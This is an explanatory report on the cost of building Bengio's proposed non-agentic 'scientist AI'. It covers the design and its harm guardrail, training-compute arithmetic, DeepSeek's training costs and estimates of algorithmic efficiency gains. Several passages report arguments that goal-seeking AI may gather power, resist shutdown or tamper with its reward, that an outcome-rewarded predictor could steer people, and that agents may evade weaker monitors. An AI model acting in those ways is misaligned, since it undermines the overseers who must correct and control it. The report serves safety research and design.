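# Do Efficiency Gains and Open Weights Lower the Budget for Competitive Scientist AI?

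## What is scientist AI, and what decides its cost?

Scientist AI is a proposed type of AI that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act over many steps to reach a goal and which the leading AI companies are racing to build. Its main developer is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with Bengio as scientific director. When Bengio gave an interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, far less than the leading AI companies spend.

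Whether such a small budget can pay for a useful scientist AI depends on how large its neural network must be, how much text the network must learn from, and how much of other developers' work LawZero can reuse. All three depend on what people want the system to do.

### How developers make ordinary language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the network and slightly adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each next token a little better. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions.

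Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, a person or program scores the results, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Long training of this kind on multi-step tasks is a large part of what makes a language model a good agent. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models.

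Some developers publish the parameters of their finished models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them, and train them further on new data or a new objective (fine-tuning). A developer can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation).

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) objects to both stages of the usual way of training AI. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate people, who deceive one another and try to stay alive. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, and a system that seeks outcomes has reason to gather power, resist shutdown or tamper with its reward, whatever its original goal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientist AI, their proposed alternative, can use the same raw text, network architecture and basic training algorithm, and that only the training objective and the presentation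 of the data need to change. If he is right, scientist AI can also use most of what the industry has learned about training networks cheaply.

### One sentence through the pipeline

The 2025 proposal combined a "world model", which generates theories to explain data, with an "inference machine", which answers questions using those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) recasts the design around a single network, the Predictor, with a helper called the Explainer. Following one false sentence through the design shows how the parts fit together.

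If the training text includes a web page that reads "the Earth is flat", an ordinary base model learns that these words tend to follow one another. Scientist AI is instead trained on a rewritten version, such as "the author of this page stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting step contextualization and the resulting record a communication act. They reserve the plain factual form ("the Earth orbits the Sun") for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have actually been run, and proven statements. Nearly everything else on the internet becomes a communication act. They set out what contextualization must achieve but leave the algorithm for later.

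The Predictor then trains on these records. Given a statement *y* and a context *x*, it returns a number *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true when *x* is. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior:

P<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*) = P<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, D<sub>n</sub>)

Here P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, the weight each possible account of the world has before any evidence, with shorter accounts getting more, and D<sub>n</sub> is the set of *n* contextualized records. In words, the right answer is the probability of *y* given the context and all the data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for all the statements one could make about the world, so the network approximates it, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate.

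So far the Predictor has learned only that somebody made a claim, but a user wants to know whether the claim is true. For each record, the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for what was observed. When the record is a claim, the candidates must include the truth of that claim. For the flat-Earth page, the candidates might be "the Earth is flat" and "the author belongs to a group that shares false beliefs". The Predictor has to assign a probability to each. A flat Earth would account for the page but conflict with most other records about the planet, while the misguided group is consistent with all of them. The probability of a flat Earth therefore falls toward zero, and a thousand more pages repeating the claim should not raise it much.

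A user can ask the trained system "Did this author say that the Earth is flat?" and get a probability near one, then ask "Is the Earth flat?" and get a probability near zero. Bengio's complaint about ordinary language models is that they can only answer the first kind of question, about what some person would say. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, replied that today's models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, provided the model isn't playing a believer, and turned to biases that most people share, where there is no unbiased majority for a model to imitate. Those biases seem a better test, because the flat Earth example shows how the system works but not that it improves on existing models.

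The Predictor can answer in a single pass or average its answers over several sets of statements from the Explainer. Averaging should be more reliable, but it uses more computing power for every question.

One further condition governs the whole of training. Bengio and colleagues call it consequence-invariance: nothing in training may reward the network for what its answers bring about in the world. Bengio's comparison is with a climate model, which has no stake in what people do with its forecasts. Without the condition, even a pure question-answerer could go wrong. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its *future* predictions would score better in a world that was simpler to predict, and could score better still by steering people toward one. Training on a fixed set of past records removes that reward. (The mathematical safety guarantee also assumes that the developer trains from scratch.)

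Before the system releases an answer, the scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the Predictor, queries the Predictor again to estimate how much more likely a specified harm *H* is if the system releases the answer than if it withholds it. This check, called the guardrail, measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer when the rise reaches a threshold that people have set. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would block it. A rise from 10% to 20% is only about 0.8 in log-odds and would pass, so the threshold needs to be chosen carefully where the background risk is already high. Telling someone that the Earth is almost certainly not flat doesn't meaningfully change the odds of any harm, so the system releases that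 answer.

The same check works on other systems' actions. Suppose an AI agent that maintains an airline's route planner proposes a patch that calculates distances as if the Earth were flat. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also use a software patch as an example. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The surrounding code would then compare these estimates with preset limits to decide whether to let the patch through, ask a person or fall back on something safer.

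The Predictor only returns probabilities, but a short program can turn it into an agent. The program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve a goal, carries out the best one, adds the result to the context, and repeats. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues listed building such an agent among the ways a user might misuse the system, intentionally or not. In the later interview Bengio described an agent built on the Predictor as the research program's next step after the guardrail. One network would be trained both to choose actions and to judge their harm, so that the part choosing actions doesn't learn to exploit mistakes by the part judging them. The 2026 safety proof covers only the Predictor, not such agents.

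### Three jobs

As a guardrail, scientist AI would check the actions that someone else's agent proposes and block those whose risk of harm is too high. As a scientific tool, it would propose explanations for data and identify the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, which human researchers would then run. As a replacement for agents, it would run inside a scaffold and do the planning and acting that customers now use agents for.

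The guardrail and the scientific tool appear on every list of uses the developers give, including the one on LawZero's *Research* page. The use of scientist AI to replace agents is less settled. The 2025 proposal presents it as a "safer yet powerful alternative to agents", but the third use it names is helping researchers design superintelligent systems more safely, rather than replacing agents. Bengio speaks plainly of building a capable agent from scientist AI in the interview.

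"Competitive" means something different for each job, because the rivals differ.

A scientist AI guardrail competes with the monitors that companies already run. Bengio describes two kinds. One is a small network trained to detect particular harms, which a smarter agent may learn to evade. The other is a full-scale language model, which roughly doubles the computing cost and may itself be dishonest. To be worth buying, the guardrail has to catch more than these monitors do at an affordable cost per action, but it doesn't have to write software or run a business.

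A scientific tool has to be better in its own field than the alternatives a laboratory could use, which may be specialized programs, such as those that predict how proteins fold, or general models. A chemistry tool doesn't need to be useful outside chemistry.

A replacement for agents, by contrast, must do most of what frontier agents do, about as well and at a similar price. That standard rises whenever a company releases a better agent.

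### From operations to dollars

The largest computing cost in making a model from scratch is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into adjusting its parameters. A rule of thumb gives it to within a modest error:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To predict a token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many again, so four more. (Some networks, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these only the active parameters count.)

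The cost of a training run can be calculated from its number of operations, the speed of the chip, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilization), and the chip's hourly price. One example is a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its size is in the range that interests Bengio, who wants to train scientist AI models of under about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with open-weight models of the same size.

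| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| Work done per chip-hour | 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 40% × 3,600 seconds | 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations |
| Chip-hours | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 500,000 |
| Cost | 500,000 × $2 | $1 million |

The chip speed is roughly the peak of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The 40% utilization and the $2 an hour are round assumptions. Halving utilization to 20%, or doubling the price to $4 an hour, would double the cost of the run to $2 million. A thousand such chips would finish the run in about three weeks.

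Network size matters much more than any of these. Developers generally train a larger network on more text, and compute grows with the product of the two. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens require a hundred times the compute, so on the same assumptions the $1 million run becomes a $100 million run. The budget therefore depends heavily on which of the three jobs it has to cover.

The formula covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, any later reinforcement learning, the data, and salaries. It also leaves out the compute needed to use the model, about two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A guardrail uses this compute on every action it checks, for as long as it is in service.

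Scientist AI adds two training costs. Some model or program has to contextualize the entire training text before training starts. And because the Predictor must score the Explainer's candidate statements as well as the records themselves, each record may take more passes through the network than the factor of six covers. Bengio, who designed the method, told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect the cost to differ much from that of an ordinary model. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and the method hasn't yet been proven at scale.

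### What the two sides disagree about

People who think a modest budget could be enough start from how cheaply followers have trained good models. Better methods and data keep improving algorithmic efficiency, so a given capability takes less and less compute. Followers gain in particular because they can copy what the leaders had to discover (the yearly fall in the compute they need is called catch-up efficiency). Open-weight models let a small developer skip pretraining and pay only for fine-tuning. Much useful work is also narrow. Bengio and colleagues point out that most scientific investigations stay within one domain, and suggest that networks specialized in that domain might be sufficient for now.

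The opposing view is that none of this would displace agents. The leading companies can apply the same efficiency gains to far larger budgets, so by the time a follower releases a cheap model, they already have a better one. A customer who can rent a frontier agent has little reason to accept a weaker but more honest substitute. Narrow models cannot take over work that spans many fields. Bengio himself agrees with this view when it comes to replacing agents. He told 80,000 Hours that an agentic scientist AI would need computing power and a network similar to the state of the art, which LawZero could not pay for. He plans to use small demonstrations to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to fund the large version.

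The guardrail's cost is the most uncertain. In the interview, Bengio said a guardrail needs less compute than an agent because predicting harm is a more specialized task. But the 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", because otherwise the agent might find a way around it. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a network can match a frontier agent at judging harm while lagging behind it at nearly everything else. If that is possible, a fairly small budget could cover a guardrail. Otherwise, guarding a frontier agent is itself a frontier-scale project, and science is the only one of the three jobs a small developer could do alone.

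## What did DeepSeek's low training costs include?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, provided the best-known evidence that a strong model can be trained on a modest budget. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that training a foundation model cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News.

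DeepSeek's figure is believable, but it covers only the final training run. The research behind V3 probably cost tens of millions of dollars in computing alone.

### Checking the arithmetic

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the run into three stages. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, further training on longer texts took 119,000, and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek estimated that renting these chips for the run would cost $5.576 million.

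The rule of thumb for training compute gives an independent check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This averages about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per chip-hour over pretraining, or 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. That rate is good but plausible, so the reported hours can be explained without a secret method or a hidden stock of chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result from standard formulas, which predict 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 2.5 million chip-hours. Its predicted cost is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing.

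DeepSeek reported an even smaller number in its paper on R1, a model that works through mathematics and programming problems at length before answering. The supplementary material of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, put R1's training cost at $294,000. But R1 starts from V3's base model, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on that model.

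This figure can be rebuilt too. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives 198 hours for R1-Zero, a preliminary version, 80 hours for R1 itself, and 5,000 chip-hours for preparing fine-tuning examples. On 512 H800s:

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $295,000. (BestHub prints 648 chips, which must be a mistake, since other outlets report 512 and 648 would give about $370,000.) R1 therefore added about 5% to the cost of V3. This shows that teaching an existing model to reason was cheap in 2025, but it is a poor guide to what a reasoning model would cost a developer who has no base model.

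### How DeepSeek kept the run cheap

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. In a "dense" network, every token passes through every parameter. V3 splits the bulkiest part of most layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Every token also passes through a shared part of the layer, but it uses only about 6% of the model's parameters in total. A dense network with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations, and pretraining it on the same text would have cost nearly $100 million at the same price per operation. The dense network would probably also have been a better model, so the saving at equal quality is less than eighteenfold.

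If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to discourage this with a penalty in the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score only when choosing experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

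A second saving came from 8-bit arithmetic. Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers, and halving the length in theory doubles the speed of the multiplications that make up most of the work. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force the software to scale down the values around it until the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups (128 at a time for the signals passing through the network), so a large value affects only its own group. It also moved running totals into a more precise format at regular intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the network at 16 bits or more. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

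DeepSeek also had to keep the chips from sitting idle while data moved between them. The experts are spread over many servers, so each token's data has to travel to the servers holding its experts and back. On this cluster, moving the data took about as long as the calculations, and doing one after the other would have nearly doubled the length of the run. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, processes two batches of text at once, so that data for one batch moves while the chips calculate on the other. The router also sends each token to at most four servers, which limits traffic over the slower links.

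The fourth technique, compressed attention memory, mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run. When a language model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token and uses them to compute the next one. With a long text, these numbers fill the chip's memory. V3 instead stores one short vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This hardly affects the $5.576 million training cost, but it would help a good deal with running a guardrail that has to read an agent's long history before every action.

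DeepSeek described all four methods openly, so another developer can copy them. The work of identifying the right methods is a separate cost.

### What the figure omits

DeepSeek's researchers state the main omission themselves. The total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation, researchers retrain a model with one component removed or changed to see what that component contributes.)

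The 8-bit tests show how expensive such experiments can be. The larger test model resembled DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, which uses about 21 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek trained the test model twice on roughly a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit. The two runs took about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in total, or about $400,000 at V3's cost per operation. By that estimate, testing this one technique cost 8% as much as the final pretraining run. The R1 figure also leaves out preparatory work. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, DeepSeek used older A100 chips for preparatory work on a smaller prototype.

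The cost of failed runs is harder to estimate, because the $5.576 million figure doesn't cover any attempts that DeepSeek abandoned before V3's official run. DeepSeek reports that the official run never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, so little of that money was wasted. A team trying a new training objective for the first time should probably expect more problems during training.

The figure already includes part of the hardware cost, because rental prices cover some of what the owner paid for the chips. Buying 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $60 million up front, before networking and buildings, but the owner could reuse them for other models. A developer that rents can avoid this upfront cost.

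The V3 figure also excludes salaries and data. A year's pay for a hundred researchers at $100,000 each would have cost nearly twice as much as the run. The only available comparison for data spending is with much larger companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek surely spent far less, but it could also use the outputs of its own R1-series model in V3's post-training. This helps explain why post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, a total that doesn't include making the R1 model.

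The reported costs also exclude other people's research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 17 of V3's pretraining innovations to their origins and found that only five came from DeepSeek. Even that share may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. About half of the 36 innovations in V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took no more computing to develop than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A small laboratory could have afforded many of them individually. But Barnett counted only experiments reported in the published papers, so the total computing used to find the innovations, including failed ideas, was higher.

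The Decoder notes that outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Estimates at the upper end probably include the cost of chips and staff that DeepSeek also used for other models.

### How companies split their compute

Data from other companies can narrow this range. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. It estimates the cost of the final runs from the number of computing operations used to train each released model, and matches spending in each period to models released about three months later.

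| Company | Yearly R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest was spent on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's, because one video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training compute. Excluding its video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research for those models. The shares also measure spending, and experiments make up a smaller share of operations because chips spend more time idle during research.

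Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Z.ai's figure is some evidence against the view that followers can skip most of the research, though three companies are too few to settle the question.

If DeepSeek divided its spending as these companies did, it would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on research computing in all, including the $5.576 million final run. This estimate is crude because the shares describe a company's whole output over a year and V3 is one model, but it is still a better guide to the cost of developing V3 than the price of the final run.

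The gap looks at least as wide at the frontier. In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocated research compute during one week in July. Safety work used about 6% and research done by AI systems about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure is the share used for final training runs, but two later disclosures allow a rough estimate of it.

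Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes reinforcement learning. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use about 30 times V3's training compute and cost about $160 million at V3's cost per operation.

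Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even six training runs at the ceiling would cost about $1 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D spending. This estimate could be too low, since Anthropic's largest models may exceed the ceiling and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. But it is consistent with what Denain and Wu found for OpenAI.

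These bills are also growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, Anthropic spends the price of V3's final run in about an hour and a quarter.

### Whether the pattern has held

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Their pretraining costs can be estimated from their sizes and the number of tokens they were trained on, assuming DeepSeek paid as much per operation as it did for V3.

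| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Pretraining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $5.3 million (DeepSeek's figure) |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about $4 million (estimate) |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about $16 million (estimate) |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beats the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks, although it took only about three-quarters as many operations to pretrain as V3 did. DeepSeek judged that the more ambitious V4-Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning, which would put it about three to six months behind the frontier of the time. Two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi-K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, did about as well as V4-Pro on public tests of agents.

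However, pretraining cost is becoming a less complete measure of what such models cost in total. For V4, DeepSeek first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a separate specialist for each of several fields, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. The estimates in the table exclude this work. Leaving out post-training made almost no difference to V3's total, but it could make a large difference to V4's.

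With more reasoning time, V4-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but it does worse on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks. For scientist AI, a small budget therefore seems to go further on a system that reasons about a question than on one that has to replace an agent.

### An ordinary point on the trend, or proof that small budgets suffice?

V3 looks cheap mainly in comparison with the $100 million Altman mentioned. If V3 did at least as well as OpenAI's 2023 models for $5.6 million, the cost of that level of performance fell about eighteenfold in some 20 months, or five- to sixfold a year. That rate is well within the plausible range given by Epoch AI, which estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls twofold to fiftyfold a year, with a best guess of tenfold. The comparison is rough because Altman's figure was only a lower bound and may have covered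 more than a final run, and because the price of computing also changed. But V3 would need a special explanation only if it had been several times cheaper.

People who draw the stronger conclusion, that small budgets suffice, can fairly reply that even an ordinary trend of falling training costs helps small developers. If anyone could train a model like V3 for a few million dollars in 2024, a better one should be affordable now, and V4-Flash supports this. The techniques are public, and the arithmetic is correct.

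DeepSeek had its own research program, a predecessor to V3 on which it had already tested the main design choices, and a cluster of some 2,000 chips, so V3 is not an example of a model from a developer with a small budget. Z.ai and MiniMax, which compete at a similar level, each spent well over $100 million a year on research computing. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a competent team can *repeat* a known recipe for about the price of the final run.

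LawZero could copy DeepSeek's mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling, but it would have to pay for its own experiments on contextualization and on training the Predictor. Its $35 million would cover six final runs the size of V3's but might not cover the research computing for one, which comes to $25–58 million on Denain and Wu's ratios, excluding salaries.

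## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, a difference large enough to determine what a small developer can afford. At twofold a year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost $2.5 million in two years. At sixtyfold, it would cost less than $3,000.

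The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The highest estimates track developers catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached, often using a stronger model's outputs. The lowest count little besides improvements to the training method. LawZero wants to train from scratch with a new objective, so it should probably plan on a twofold to sixfold reduction.

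### How researchers measure efficiency

A company can measure its own gains in algorithmic efficiency by training models with the old and new methods side by side. Outsiders usually have to estimate these gains from released models. For each model, they need the release date, a measure of capability and the amount of training compute. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right.

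The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), it found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. The calculation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho has since called that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's newsletter, and concedes that true progress might have been as much as nine times slower, as the researcher Parker Whitfill had argued. The data also stop before models began to reason at length, so the roughly threefold yearly gain is best treated as a historical estimate.

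Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the shortage of long-lived benchmarks by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. They then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores under this formula:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to 0% if it is much weaker, and close to 100% if it is much stronger. Two models can therefore be compared even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark.

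The next step relates capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

In this equation, *k* is the capability a developer gains from using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which reduces the compute needed to reach the same *C* by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

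Because *k* sits inside an exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference to the answer:

| Models used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | about 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | about 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | about 20-fold |

Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute than their predecessors, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is different and are more suspicious of that result. Including the statistical error, their range is onefold to fiftyfold. When they tracked the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, they got about ninefold.

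One simple comparison suggests the lower half of this range is more likely. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's 2020 model GPT-3, but does much better on a broad knowledge test. Using these and other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year.

### Catching up with a known capability

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of common benchmarks. For each score level, it fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, to measure how fast the minimum was falling. A weighted average of the lines gave about a 60-fold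 drop per year, and the median line gave 16-fold.

Each line rests on only a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that this can produce ludicrous results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two wasteful models were driving the result. Many researchers believe that Meta and xAI made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute when they trained Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If a trend line starts from such a model, the next developer to reach the same capability looks extraordinarily efficient. Shah suggested measuring separately how fast developers catch up with Llama or Grok and how fast they catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

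The MIRI researcher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew the claim that those models drove the result. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, because later models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks. They are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

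Shah and the MIRI researcher ended up fairly close in their views. Shah forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2 would fall about 13-fold in the year after its release in September 2025, and the MIRI researcher considered that quite likely. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold. The median of 16-fold seems a better summary of the data than the headline 60-fold, since one steep line can pull up an average.

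Followers can improve so much faster than sixfold a year partly because of distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of Google's BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself, which is why Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. A developer that can't or won't train on a stronger model's outputs shouldn't plan on a sixteenfold fall.

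### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The studies above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails for the improvements that matter most.

They started from the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 paper found between 2012 and 2023, and tried to account for it one improvement at a time. On a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, they swapped individual components for older ones, such as the way the network encodes word order or the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the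 improvements partly overlap. Including other people's estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to predict text moderately well and 29 times as much to predict it better, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage. By contrast, the gap between a modern Transformer and one without the later improvements stayed nearly constant.

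A second change also mattered more in large runs. In 2020, a paper led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger networks and relatively little into more text. In 2022, DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model found that the two should grow in proportion. Correcting the old advice made little difference in small runs, but by 2023 it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. Together with the smaller improvements, which contributed another factor of 2.6, the two changes explain a gain of about 3,400-fold, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,400-fold gain.

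Measured efficiency can therefore rise without anyone inventing anything. If developers had only trained larger Transformers, the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and a study that used LSTMs as its baseline would have recorded rapid progress. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve when measured against dense Transformers, because the series is always twice as efficient as they are.

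The evidence for such large effects is thin, though. The LSTM runs stayed below 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend to about 100,000 times more compute than the data cover. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and didn't test different training data. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than methods that need ever-larger runs. Some gains do seem to depend on scale, but the evidence seems too weak to support the 88% figure.

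### What this means for a small model

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored large developers. Their small-scale estimate, only about 20-fold progress over the whole period, is for a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which a modern chip finishes in under half a minute. The 8-billion-parameter scientist AI described earlier would take 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 55 times as much as their 2023 reference, so it would get almost the full benefit of both the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

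Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale-dependence with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by a factor of 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. If the saving grew steadily between those sizes, the 8-billion-parameter run would need about a third of the compute, which is a smaller saving than a frontier run would get but still most of the benefit.

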